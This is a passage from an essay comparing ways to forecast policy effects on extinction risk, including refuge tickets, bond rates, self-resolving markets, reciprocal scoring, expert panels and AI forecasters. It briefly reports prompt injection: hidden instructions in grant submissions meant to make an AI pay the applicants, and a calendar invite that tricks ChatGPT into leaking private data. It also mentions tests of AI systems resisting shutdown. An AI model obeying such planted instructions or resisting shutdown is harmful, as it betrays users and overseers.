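An exchange could make these loans conditional on a policy, with the lender paying only if the government adopts it. Suppose a pessimist who cannot borrow elsewhere thinks the chance of extinction by 2030 is 30% under N and 10% under Q. She would promise to repay up to $185 for $100 today if the country adopted N, but only $144 under Q. The gap would show which policy she considers more dangerous. But competition among lenders would push both repayments down towards $129, closing the gap.

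### Tickets to a refuge

Hanson proposed trading tickets to a refuge, which would still be valuable after money had lost its value. Overcoming Bias' *Refuge Markets* imagines a shelter in a mine, stocked with years of food and power and always occupied by about eighty people, thirty of them amateurs who hold tickets. Buyers pay for a place years ahead, and their winnings are a better chance of survival, so nobody has to pay them after the disaster.

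Ticket prices would also rise with general wealth and the local economy. Overcoming Bias' *Compare Refuge, Resort* therefore pairs each shelter with a nearby "resort" that is equally spartan but offers little protection, such as a cheap hotel above the refuge. A subsidised market maker would exchange one kind of ticket for the other, and the number of resort tickets needed to buy one refuge ticket would indicate the danger. Hanson estimates that a $2 million shelter could keep 36 people alive for four years, at less than $14,000 per person per year.

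The exchange rate would be roughly

1 + p × g × L ÷ v

where p is the chance of a disaster during the stay, g is how much the refuge improves the holder's chance of surviving it, L is what she would pay for her life, and v is what the stay is worth otherwise. Suppose a month's stay is worth $1,000, the chance of disaster that month is 1 in 10,000, the refuge raises the chance of survival by 50 percentage points, and buyers value their lives at $10 million. A refuge ticket then costs 1.5 resort tickets. If the buyers valued their lives at $20 million, it would cost two, although the danger was the same. With only a few dozen places for sale, the price would depend heavily on a few rich and frightened buyers.

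Comparing two policies removes much of this problem. Hanson would sell tickets valid only if the government begins a given programme, such as geo-engineering, and others valid only if it doesn't. If the exchange rate is 1.75 with the programme and 1.5 without it, and the buyers and the value of the shelter are the same in both cases, the programme makes disaster one and a half times as likely.

This applies only to disasters that the refuge would survive. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) shows that the price ratio of two assets that pay out on the same date depends only on futures in which somebody still values the payment. The ticket exchange rate, like W, therefore leaves out futures in which everyone dies, including the people in the shelter. If a policy replaced survivable disasters with ones that no shelter could withstand, refuge tickets would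 become cheaper and the policy would look safer. Hanson suggests several grades of refuge, so that prices would show how large a disaster traders expect, but those prices would still leave out any disaster that would destroy the strongest refuge.

Fox points out that ticket holders would also have to reach the refuge in time and find that the people in charge still honoured tickets. Hanson would sell several tickets for each place, in order of priority, in case some holders didn't turn up. One reader predicted that powerful people would confiscate the tickets at the first sign of war. Hanson answers that prices are useful as long as there is a substantial chance that the refuge will honour tickets, and that comparisons between policies go wrong only if the policy itself changes that chance. This is convincing for geo-engineering, but less so for a policy that might lead to a coup. Ticket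 sales would not cover the cost, so somebody would have to subsidise the refuge for the information and for the extra chance that some people survive.

### Counting near misses

Bets on events that people survive settle normally. *Futarchy, Xrisks, and near misses* suggests markets in large meteors passing between the Earth and the Moon, conventional wars involving nuclear powers, and rates of nuclear or biotechnology accidents. Because these events recur, traders who underestimate them soon lose money, as they do with storms. Such markets would fit easily into futarchy, since traders would bet on the number of accidents under N and under Q, and the bets could settle each year.

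The price would be a forecast of near misses, and someone would have to convert it into a chance of extinction:

chance of extinction = expected near misses × chance that one becomes extinction

Suppose traders expect four serious laboratory accidents a year under the status quo and two under a new safety law. If one accident in 10,000 leads to extinction, the law cuts the yearly risk of extinction from 0.04% to 0.02%. If one in a million does, the law cuts it from 0.0004% to 0.0002%. The risk halves in both cases, but the size of the reduction differs by a factor of 100, depending on the assumed chance that an accident leads to extinction. The law could also raise the risk while reducing accidents. If it halves accidents by moving dangerous work into a few large laboratories, where each accident is three times as likely to end in extinction, the risk rises by half.

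Meteors are the easiest case because geometry can be used to estimate how often a near miss would have been an impact. The Moon is about 60 Earth radii away, so an object passing within that distance at random has roughly a 1-in-3,600 chance of hitting the Earth, before allowing for gravity. Nobody has a comparable figure for how often a war between nuclear powers would end in extinction.

One way to supply it is to extrapolate from smaller disasters. Hanson (2007), in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, notes that the severity of many kinds of disaster seems to follow a power law, which means that the chance of a disaster falls by a constant factor each time its size doubles. For wars and earthquakes, this predicts that most of the expected harm comes from events that kill most people on Earth. The result depends heavily on the exponent. In *Speculators Foresee No Catastrophe*,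 on Overcoming Bias, Hanson calculates the chance that a shock will destroy at least 80% of the world's capital. It is one in a hundred trillion with an exponent of 23.17, but 0.6% over two centuries with an exponent of 6.27, which other economists had estimated from past falls in consumption. Even 6.27 gives only a one-in-a-million chance of losing 95% or more. Past disasters can't show whether the same curve continues as far as extinction.

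Legislators could put near misses into the welfare measure W directly, but they would have to choose how much each one counts. That weight would be their own estimate of how strongly near misses are linked to extinction, and traders could not correct it. Laboratories might also report fewer accidents once accidents counted against them.

Another proxy is a bet on a protective law. Someone who fears AI can bet that her government will restrict data centre construction, because if it does, she expects to live longer and have more use for her winnings. If many traders think this way, they will bid the contract above the law's true chance of passing. Its price would then be a poor forecast of whether the law will pass and only an indirect sign of how much they fear AI.

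### Long-term interest rates

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that the prospect of either a boom or extinction would raise real interest rates. A long bond is repaid years after it is bought, so the risk that nobody will be left to receive the repayment lowers its price, whereas that risk cancels out between two tickets for the same date. They prefer bonds to shares as an indicator because rapid growth might raise share prices, while a threat of extinction would lower them.

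Chow and colleagues support the link with growth using inflation-linked bonds from four countries, which measure real interest rates directly, and thirty years of inflation forecasts from 89 countries. In both data sets, higher expected growth goes with higher long-term rates. In their original post, they observed that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low and concluded that either AI capable of transforming the economy was decades away or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come. Investors had evidently priced in neither a boom nor much risk of extinction.

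A government would need to know how much growth people expect before it could infer the probability of extinction from the interest rate. In the earlier baseline calculation, a 3% rate with 2% expected growth implies no chance of extinction. If people instead expect 1.5% growth, the implied chance is 0.5% a year, or nearly 10% over twenty years. Forecasts of growth two decades ahead are not nearly accurate enough to detect a half-point difference.

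Economists also dispute whether rates would rise at all. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes a paper by Caleb Maresca of New York University, whose model includes households that differ in wealth and investments instead of a single average household. When AI automates most human labour in this model, growth rises from 2% to 11% and the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Chow and colleagues accept that uncertainty can also push rates down, since anxious people save more.

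The reaction of bonds to AI news is evidence against the simple prediction. Andrews and Farboodi tracked American government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. They fell mainly around releases after which forecasters on Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

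If extinction risk alone explained this, the average release would have lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.098 percentage points, where "extreme" covers both extinction and a world so rich that money no longer matters. Thirty lasting falls of that size would total almost three points, so investors in 2022 would have had to put the yearly chance at 3% or more, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi also consider lower expected growth, a shift of wealth towards people who save more, and a belief that AI will improve the government's finances, but they say their data cannot show which explanation is right.

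A reader of Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines* objected that no analyst earns anything by finding out whether the chance of doom is 1% or 10%. Commodity prices have the same weakness.

Conditional markets could use bonds. Traders would exchange "pays $1 in twenty years if N" for "pays $1 on the day of the decision if N", and do the same for Q. If N carried a 15% chance of extinction within twenty years, the future dollar would be worth about 15% less today. But for people who value each dollar in inverse proportion to their wealth, it would lose as much value if N were certain to make everyone about 18% richer, so the price would be the same for a disastrous policy and an excellent one.

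### Catastrophe bonds and liability insurance

Insurers already sell some disaster risk to investors through catastrophe bonds. The investor puts money into a trust and earns above-normal interest, but loses some or all of the money if a specified disaster happens, such as a hurricane above a certain strength. The insurer then uses that money to pay claims. Because investors pay in advance, they can't default.

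Suppose safe bonds pay 3% for a year, and a catastrophe bond pays 7% unless the catastrophe happens, in which case investors lose everything. If p is the chance of the catastrophe, an investor who is indifferent to risk breaks even on $100 when (1 − p) × $107 = $103, so p is about 3.7%. Investors usually want extra compensation for risk, so the true chance is probably lower. Adding a 5% chance that everyone dies would not change the 7% rate, because the investor would lose her money whichever bond she held. A catastrophe bond's rate can therefore reflect the risk of a pandemic that kills millions, but not the risk of extinction.

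Liability insurance has the same gap. If a law required AI companies to insure against the harm they cause, an insurer's premium would reflect the claims it expected to pay. It would leave out extinction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. It would also leave out losses above the policy's limit, so with a $1 billion limit the insurer would expect to pay the same for a $1 billion accident as for a $1 trillion one. Courts could instead fine companies for near misses in proportion to the disaster that might have followed, and insurers would then have to forecast the fines. But judges would have to estimate the chance of disaster to set those fines, so the premium would depend on the same assumed link between accidents and extinction as a market in accidents.

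Insurance has a practical advantage for evaluating a proposed safety rule. An insurer can quote one premium for a company that follows the rule and another for a company that doesn't, and it has money at stake on whichever quote the company accepts.

### Settling on what later traders report

Fox suggests betting on how people will bet later, when they are closer to the event and know more. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen have turned a version of this into a mechanism that never has to observe the outcome. Hossain, Andrade and colleagues (2026) describe how it works in *Evidence Markets*. People report probabilities one after another, and after each report the market has a fixed chance of stopping. Earlier participants earn more the closer their reports were to the last one. If the chance of stopping is 10%, the market lasts ten reports on average, and nobody knows in advance which report will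 be the last.

If a participant reports x and the last report is y, her score is

y × ln(x) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − x)

which is highest when x equals y. Suppose the last report puts the chance of extinction this century at 20%. Reporting 20% scores −0.500 and reporting 10% scores −0.545, so if a point is worth $100, the better report earns $4.44 more.

This avoids the problem that makes ordinary markets fail, because everyone gets paid within days whether or not humanity survives the century. For the earlier bill with a 15% chance of killing everyone, participants could report the expected score of 0.561, counting extinction as zero, instead of the 0.66 that an ordinary market would show. They could also report what would happen if the government imposed the bill, since settlement doesn't depend on which policy it later chooses.

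Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that each person does best by being honest if the others are. But Brown and McCormick conclude that this requires a common prior. Everyone must start from the same estimate and differ only because they have seen different evidence. A participant can then expect later reporters to learn from her report and, on average, to end up where she is now. If instead she starts at 20% and knows that the others start at 1% and won't be persuaded, she earns most by reporting about 1%. People who disagree about extinction from AI have often read the same arguments but started from very different assumptions.

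Participants can also settle on a falsehood. If everyone expects the last report to be zero, reporting zero pays best, and no later event will make them lose money. In an ordinary market, people who copy each other's mistakes lose money once the outcome is known. An AI company could also submit many reports under different names, and if it supplied half of them, one of its own would be last about half the time. Reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting another group's forecast, relies on a similar idea.

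*Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting system that would score long-range predictions partly by such methods. The system would label those scores provisional and keep them separate from scores based on observed facts. A government using a self-resolving market would need to label its results provisional too.

### Paying for evidence

Hossain and colleagues try to settle bets on something other than the participants' opinions. In their evidence market, people can bet, submit evidence, or both. Once the market has collected a set number of items, it draws the winning answer at random, and answers supported by a larger share of the items are more likely to win. Their main example is a market on which of several language models is best at a task, where each piece of evidence is a test question with its answer. An AI model checks the submissions, and people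 can stake money to dispute its verdict. The paper proves that a trader gains very little by withholding evidence.

For a policy, the question might be whether a law would make extinction more or less likely. Suppose 60 out of 100 items of evidence favour "more likely" and 40 favour "less likely". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the better-supported answer. At a temperature of 0.1, "more likely" wins with probability 88%, and at 1 it wins with probability 55%, so the price depends on a number the designer picked. The market also counts each item as either for or against, so a careful study of a laboratory leak could count the same as a weak one. Such a market could indicate which way the evidence points, but 88% would not be anybody's estimate of the danger.

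*A New Kind of Prediction Market for Science* (Klett, 2026) proposes perpetual contracts on scientific ideas, such as "language models can handle problems unlike those they were trained on", which would trade indefinitely and never settle. Scientists would open separate markets on their own experiments, which do settle, and could trade on their results before publishing them. In return, they would commit in advance to spend their profits on options that bet for or against the idea, depending on how the experiment came out. The dealers who sold those options would hedge by trading the idea contract in the same direction, which would move its price. Traders who expected most future experiments to support the idea would therefore buy the contract now.

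Klett presents this as a theoretical framework, without a formal proof or a trial. It gives researchers a reason to do work that predicts later results. But only buying pressure connects the price to the evidence, so a price of 70 cents would have no fixed meaning, and traders could keep a fashionable idea expensive for years. Experiments can test only parts of the question, such as whether AI systems resist being switched off, so someone still has to judge what the results imply about extinction.

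| Substitute | What its price can show | Could it compare policies? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment in advance | A rough minimum for one person's probability, if she has no cheaper way to borrow | Yes, if the lender pays only once the policy is adopted |
| Refuge tickets | A direction, for disasters that the refuge would survive | Yes, with tickets valid under one policy only |
| Near misses | A forecast of the proxy, which becomes a probability of extinction only with an assumed link | Yes, easily |
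| Long-term interest rates | A direction, only if expected growth and the demand for savings are known | In principle, but a boom and a disaster can look alike |
| Catastrophe bonds and liability insurance | A probability for survivable disasters, and nothing for extinction | Yes, with separate quotes for each policy |
| Self-resolving markets | A probability, if participants share a prior and report honestly | Yes, including the effect of imposing a policy |
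| Evidence markets | A direction | Yes, by putting the policy in the question |
| Perpetual contracts | A direction for future evidence | Yes, by putting the policy in the question |

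## Hybrids that use experts, statistics or AI instead of traders

Some substitutes for a bet on extinction pay people for predicting other people's forecasts, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. A government could go further and drop the market while keeping Hanson's split between choosing goals and forecasting results. Many countries already do something like this with interest rates.

### Officials with a target

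In 1997 the British government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates, but the Treasury still sets the inflation target, now 2% a year. A committee of nine at the Bank forecasts inflation and votes on the interest rate that should meet the target. If inflation misses by more than one percentage point, the Bank's governor must write to the finance minister to explain why. In an extreme emergency, the Treasury can temporarily take back control of rates.

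The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee resembles futarchy in that politicians set an inflation target and other people choose the policy. The committee also avoids the problem of hidden information, because it can ask what inflation would be if it raised rates. But members don't earn more for being right. In November 2021 the Bank expected inflation to peak at about 5%, and it reached 11.1% the following October. Part of the error was bad luck, because Russia's invasion of Ukraine had pushed up energy prices. The members kept their salaries and votes, whereas traders who had bet on 5% would have had less money for their next bets.

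The mistake was at least obvious within a year, because statisticians publish inflation figures every month. An agency that set tariffs to maximise W over twenty years could be wrong for that long before anyone could show it, and by then the people responsible would have retired.

In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano proposes a similar division for government as a whole, in which citizens choose society's aims and leave the means to legislators, officials and experts. For example, voters would decide how much they are willing to give up to help steel towns, and economists would work out whether a tariff, a subsidy or retraining would help those towns most cheaply. Citizens would choose between parties that offer different packages of aims, so nobody would have to write a formula for measuring success. This removes the incentive to game a number, but a government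 that promised to "protect steel towns" could claim success after almost any result.

Citizens who know little economics also have to judge whether economists are pursuing the public's aims or their own. Christiano argues that they can rely on intermediaries. Some politicians know enough economics to question economists, some journalists and interest groups know enough to question the politicians, and rival parties gain by exposing bad advice. Voters can also remove the government at the next election. These checks mostly reward experts for convincing other informed people, which is close to rewarding them for being right only when results come back quickly.

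### A vote corrected for ignorance

In *Against Democracy* (2016), Jason Brennan, a philosopher who defends epistocracy, describes a version called "government by simulated oracle" in which everyone still votes. Citizens vote on a policy, take a test of basic political knowledge, and report demographic details such as income, age and race. A statistical model estimates how the same population would have voted if everyone had done well on the test, and the government follows the estimate.

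Take a vote on the steel tariff with these invented figures:

| Income group | Share of voters | Share who pass the test | Support for the cut among those who pass | Support among those who fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 60% | 20% | 55% | 35% |
| Higher | 40% | 50% | 70% | 50% |

The tariff cut loses the actual vote with 47%. If only people who passed the test could vote, it would get 64%, but richer voters would cast 63% of the ballots despite being 40% of the population. The simulated oracle weights each income group by its share of the population and assumes that everyone in a group would vote like its members who passed. Support is then 0.6 × 55% + 0.4 × 70% = 61%, so the government cuts the tariff.

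The estimate has the same weakness as a conditional price. People who pass the test may differ from those who fail in ways other than knowledge. If they mostly live far from any steelworks, their support for the cut may reflect their interests, and teaching steelworkers economics wouldn't shift their votes by 20 points. The analysts can correct for where people live, but not for traits they didn't record. A fairer way to measure the effect of knowledge would be to teach a random sample of voters about tariffs and see how many change their minds.

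Brennan's design also doesn't separate values from beliefs, because each vote still combines the two. It produces no forecast of W, so nobody can check later whether the oracle was right or reward anyone for accuracy. Whoever writes the test and the model has a lot of influence. Brennan suggests letting citizens decide what the test should cover, and a legislature or court could keep the power to block the result. The design also raises the question of whether a policy that lost the actual vote would be legitimate.

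### Panels that keep score

A scored forecasting panel rewards accuracy. Members state probabilities, revise them as news arrives, and receive a score when the result comes in. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, members get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 if she says 70%, but 0.25 if she exaggerates and says 90%.

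The best evidence for panels comes from tournaments that IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, ran from 2011 to 2015. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won with thousands of volunteer forecasters. Servan-Schreiber explains that its algorithms gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people who had good records or updated often. The project also trained its forecasters and put them in teams. *Two directions for research on forecasting and decision* relays the project's own account that its best forecasts were 35% to 72% more accurate than those of four rival teams. They were also about 34% more accurate than a prediction market in which intelligence analysts with access to classified information traded.

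That last comparison is some evidence against futarchy, because the amateurs beat a market whose traders had better information. But the market was small and open only to analysts inside the organization, not to anybody with money and knowledge. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (2021) also gives horizons of only a few weeks to several months, so the record is little guide to forecasts of a tariff's effect over twenty years.

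Governments have started to use such panels. Servan-Schreiber reports that Sweden's defence research agency sends the forecasts of 20,000 volunteers to Ukrainian intelligence. His company also ran a panel on disease outbreaks for Johns Hopkins University, with 500 health professionals and a prize budget of a few thousand dollars. The panel was running when Covid-19 emerged, and the project's leader told Congress that it typically predicted outcomes about three weeks ahead.

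A government would also have to decide whom to put on a panel. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some specialists in the subjects concerned and others "superforecasters", the most accurate amateurs from tournaments like IARPA's. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so including both kinds of forecaster seems sensible.

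When the outcome won't be known in time, a common method is the Delphi technique, in which experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then revise. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, recommend using it more widely. They also show how widely experts can disagree when nothing corrects them. Two sets of researchers used the same simple model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million. Delphi lets experts find out why they disagree, but it doesn't pay them for being right.

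### Paying forecasters to predict each other

Scored panels share a limitation with markets when they judge policies. If the government cuts the tariff, the forecast of what would have happened without the cut never gets a score. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose a way to reward both forecasts:

1. The organiser recruits people with good forecasting records and divides them into two groups that cannot communicate.
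2. Everyone forecasts the outcome twice, once with no sudden change in policy and once assuming that the government imposes the policy immediately and nothing else changes.
3. The organiser finds each group's median answer to each question.
4. Forecasters earn more the closer their answers are to the other group's medians.
5. The gap between the two forecasts is the estimated causal effect of the policy.

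Forecasters assume that the policy starts at once, so they don't treat a mask rule as a sign that the pandemic is bad, whereas traders pricing a conditional bet would. But the forecast without the policy can still include some chance that the government adopts it later. Hanson found the same problem with good bills that everyone expects to pass eventually. Karger and colleagues suggest also asking what would happen if the government didn't adopt the policy.

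The method can be used on questions that never settle because, as in a self-resolving market, it pays everyone without waiting for the outcome. Forecasters do best by being honest if they expect the other group to be honest, but, as in those markets, people can also coordinate on a false answer. Karger and colleagues imagine asking three people how many will die in pandemics over the next century and giving them a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modelling. If the others know that one of them always does the careful work, and expect careful work to lead to the same answer, they can win only by doing it too and saying 500 million.

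The paper also models a forecaster who cares somewhat about the truth as well as the prize. Let t be her own estimate, m the answer she expects from the others, α the weight she gives to the truth and π the weight she gives to the prize. Her best report is

f = (α × t + π × m) ÷ (α + π)

If a panelist expects the others to agree with her on average, she reports her true estimate. If she thinks a disaster has a 20% chance but expects the others to say 1%, and the prize matters nine times as much to her as the truth, she reports 2.9%. Karger and colleagues assume that this rarely happens because everyone on the panel has a strong record.

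### What the reciprocal scoring experiments found

In June 2021 Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten things about the end of that month, including vaccinations, the oil price and the temperature in New York. They assigned people at random to three groups, and also recruited 17 superforecasters. Each online participant received $5, and five people in each group won $100. The winners were drawn by lottery in one group. In the other two, they were the people closest to the real outcome or closest to the superforecasters' answers. Accuracy is a squared error, rescaled so that lower is better:

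| Group | People | Median accuracy score |
|---|---|---|
| Prizes by lottery | 433 | −0.34 |
| Prizes for matching the real outcome | 423 | −0.53 |
| Prizes for matching superforecasters | 428 | −0.52 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 |

People paid to match the superforecasters were about as accurate as people paid to match reality, and both groups did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of possible outcomes, the people paid to match reality did significantly better than those paid to match the superforecasters (−0.61 against −0.51).

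Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, points out that this wasn't quite a test of the proposed method. Participants predicted the answers of a panel of proven experts whose own prizes depended on the real outcome, so guessing the truth was an obvious strategy. In the proposed method, two similar groups predict each other, and neither group's prizes depend on the real outcome.

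The second study used the full method. In August 2020, two teams of about a dozen skilled forecasters spent two weeks predicting American deaths from Covid-19 with and without each of thirteen policies or combinations of policies. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 means identical rankings. They expected a three-week stay-at-home order, a mask mandate and free masks to together prevent over 40,000 deaths in 2020. Later research supported some of their conclusions, such as the small benefit of banning gatherings of more than 50 people, but found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders, which they had ranked as the best single policy.

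Their median forecast of total deaths for 2020 was 280,000, far below the reported US figure of just under 379,000. The error of 99,000 is more than twice the estimated effect of the best combination of policies. If the forecasts with and without a policy had similar errors, subtracting one from the other would largely cancel them out. The rankings might therefore still be right, but the teams' agreement doesn't show that they were.

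### When both groups make the same mistake

If both groups share an error, reciprocal scoring rewards people for repeating it. If a forecaster on the Covid panel had correctly predicted 379,000 deaths while the other team's median was 280,000, she would have earned less than a colleague who said 280,000, and the organiser would have had no reason to correct the payments. Both teams could read the same epidemiological models, so a flaw in those models could easily have affected both. In a survey afterwards, 7 of 19 respondents admitted they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

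People with private knowledge face the same pressure. Karger and colleagues discuss a forecaster who finds an important article in a language that few others read. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, about 0.5%. But to change that team's median, a person who finds the article also has to share it and convince others. By contrast, a trader in a market earns most when nobody else has read the article.

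Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding answers that nobody can check, and concludes that there is too little evidence to recommend using them in policy yet. In one experiment with a related method, players soon learned to coordinate on false answers that paid better, and people who received a flat fee were more honest. That game was simple and lasted many rounds, which made coordination easy. Lehmann notes that ordinary scoring still works if there is only a chance that the answer will be checked. A government could therefore collect forecasts for 100 small programmes, run proper trials of five chosen at random, and pay forecasters only for their forecasts on those five. It couldn't do this for a policy that might cause extinction, so Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, turn to reciprocal scoring for such risks.

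One safeguard is to choose groups with different views. Karger and colleagues describe a proposal by other researchers to identify four rival schools of thought on China and reward forecasters for predicting what each would say. Forecasters would have to understand views they reject, although the organiser would still have to decide how to combine the four answers.

### People choose the goal and AI systems compete

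Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has proposed a design in which people set the objective and AI systems compete to meet it. The Daily Hodl (2025) reports that he warned against simply letting an AI hand out money, because applicants would fill their submissions with hidden instructions to pay them. He was responding to a demonstration of how hidden commands in a calendar invitation might trick ChatGPT into revealing private data. In his alternative, anyone can enter a model in a contest or check the models, and a human jury evaluates them.

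*Distilled Human Judgment* describes a trial that divided money among 4,300 open-source software projects. Buterin had committed more than $170,000 to the trial. No jury could study them all, so jurors made individual comparisons, judging, for example, whether project A or project B mattered more to project C, and by how much. Each competing model assigned every project a share of the credit. If a juror said that A mattered four times as much as B, a model that gave A three times B's share would lose a little accuracy. A combination of the models that best matched the jurors then set the payments.

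The jurors therefore supply the goal, and the models forecast what the jurors would say about projects they never saw. A model gains influence when its forecasts are close to the jurors' answers. If hidden instructions fooled one model, it would become less accurate and lose influence. But a model that understood software better than the jurors would also lose influence when it disagreed with them, because their opinions are the only standard. For a tariff, a government would do better to score the models on W, or on published figures that go into it, and use the jury only for questions of value.

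### How AI forecasters compare with the best people

The main comparison of AI and human forecasters is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions come from prediction markets and regularly updated data. In 2025 superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, according to the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The typical member of the public had fallen from second place to 22nd in a year. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, which suggested they would catch up with superforecasters in late 2026.

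The Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in July 2026. The institute acknowledged that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. It planned a new round for autumn 2026. Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the models were being compared with people who had stopped taking part two years earlier. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its objection is sound. It had also pointed out that four Google DeepMind models were ahead of the superforecasters on a preliminary ranking in March 2026, and that three had dropped behind by April as more questions resolved.

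Other evidence suggests that the best people were still slightly ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* used Metaculus's results to estimate that by July 2026 the best AI systems would score about 31, compared with 36 for top professionals. A system in *Agentic Forecasting using Sequential Bayesian Updating of Linguistic Beliefs* matched the superforecasters, scoring 71.0 to their 70.9, but the 400 questions were about events that had already happened. A model that searches the web in such a test may find the answer, and *AI forecasting in 2026* argues that claims of parity have not ruled this out.

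The comparison with markets matters more for futarchy. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) analysed the ForecastBench questions that gave forecasters the current market price. By August 2026, 442 forecasters had done worse than that price, and none, including the superforecasters, had reliably beaten it. A forecaster could have matched the market by repeating the price. Some of the accuracy credited to AI on those questions may therefore come from traders, and a country that replaced its markets with AI would lose that source of information.

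None of these tests covers the effect of a policy over twenty years. AI systems may also share errors more than people do. Zhang and colleagues list this as a risk of their worldwide forecasting system, because many apparently independent forecasts could come from similar models. Reciprocal scoring between two groups of AI systems trained on the same text would reward them for agreeing on errors they learned from it.

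### Cost, speed, openness and capture

| Design | Main cost | Time needed | How an outsider can change the forecast | Easiest way to capture it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision market | Subsidy for trading | One or two weeks under Hanson's plans | Bet against the price | Outspend other traders |
| Agency with a target | Salaries | Weeks, or days in a crisis | Persuade officials | Appoint friendly officials |
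| Simulated oracle | A national vote and test | Months | Persuade voters | Write the test or the model |
| Scored panel | Fees and small prizes | Days or weeks | Build a good record and join | Choose the members or the questions |
| Reciprocal scoring | Fees and small prizes | Two weeks in the Covid study | Persuade members of both groups | Get members to collude |
| Competing AI systems | Computing and a jury | Minutes, plus the jury's time | Enter a better model | Control the models or what they read |

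Panels are much cheaper than markets. The health panel needed a few thousand dollars in prizes, while the sponsor of a national market with b at $10 million could lose $6.9 million. Panels and AI systems can also study a stadium licence that would attract no traders. They can estimate a small effect directly, whereas in a market it has to be read from the gap between two noisy prices.

Whether a market or a panel is easier to capture depends on who is trying. Steel firms can legally and anonymously push a market price, and they get their money back if the bill fails. To control a panel of twelve, they would have to bribe six members, because taking the median protects the panel's forecast as it does the figures for W. A minister has an easier way to control a panel. She can't appoint the traders in an open market, but she can appoint the panel or choose its questions, and neither would leave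 a trace in the members' scores.

A country could use a forecast from a panel or an AI system to set the opening price of a subsidised market. If W would average 0.62 after the tariff cut and the market opens at 0.50, a sponsor with b at $10 million can expect to lose about $291,000 when traders move the price to 0.62. If a panel's forecast lets the market open at 0.60, the expected loss is about $8,400. Anyone who knew that the panel was wrong could still bet against it. But traders together could expect to win only about $8,400 from the sponsor, and only if the country cut the tariff, so an analyst who needs $5,000 to study the tariff might decide not to bother.

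## Political equality and the authority of forecasts

Suppose traders predict correctly that cutting the steel tariff would raise W, and the cut becomes law. A steelworker who loses her job has to live with a decision made by traders she did not elect, who were betting for profit. Defenders of futarchy can tell her that the forecast was right, but the philosopher David Estlund argues that this kind of answer isn't enough.

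### Why being right does not make someone boss

According to Bleeding Heart Libertarians, a political philosophy blog, Estlund splits the case for rule by experts into three claims: some political questions have correct answers, some people know those answers better than others do, and their knowledge justifies giving them political authority. He accepts the first two but calls the third the expert/boss fallacy. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" in *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), part of a Cato Unbound debate with Bryan Caplan.

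He illustrates this with religion. If knowing best gave people the right to make laws, whether Catholics could rule everyone else would depend only on whether they were correct. He thinks the argument is no better when economists take the place of Catholics. It lacks a justification that people with a wide range of reasonable views could accept, including people who are mistaken. The justification need not satisfy someone who rejects a government because it doesn't make him king, but it must satisfy someone who doubts the pope's moral wisdom, even if the pope is wise.

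John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes is a harder case. Estlund, in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, agrees that a well-educated population would tend to rule more wisely. But it doesn't follow that a country would do better by giving more votes to people who are already educated. Biases that educated people share could cancel out the benefit of their education. Researchers can correct for known differences such as race and class, but citizens can reasonably worry about differences that nobody has thought to check.

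Caplan replied in Cato Unbound (2006) that "because I know best" is a more satisfactory reason for ruling than "because there are more of us". Estlund accepts that majorities also boss people, but claims only that some bosses are legitimate. The philosopher Thomas Mulligan argues that Estlund's test would rule out democracy along with every other plausible system. This is a serious objection because many reasonable people doubt that majorities decide well.

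Futarchy avoids part of Estlund's argument because nobody certifies the traders as wise. Citizens only have to accept that open betting forecasts W better than other methods do. *Authority and Expertise* suggests that obeying an expert makes little sense if finding a reliable one is as hard as judging the question yourself. The steelworker may not know which economist to trust, but if futarchy had thirty years of public records, she could check how closely prices had matched W. Those records would not show what W would have been without the tariff cut, so she could still reasonably doubt that it helped.

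### Whether voters should also decide the facts

Under futarchy, a steelworker could vote for representatives who promise to give steel towns double weight in W, the measure of national welfare, but she could not vote on whether a tariff cut would hurt those towns.

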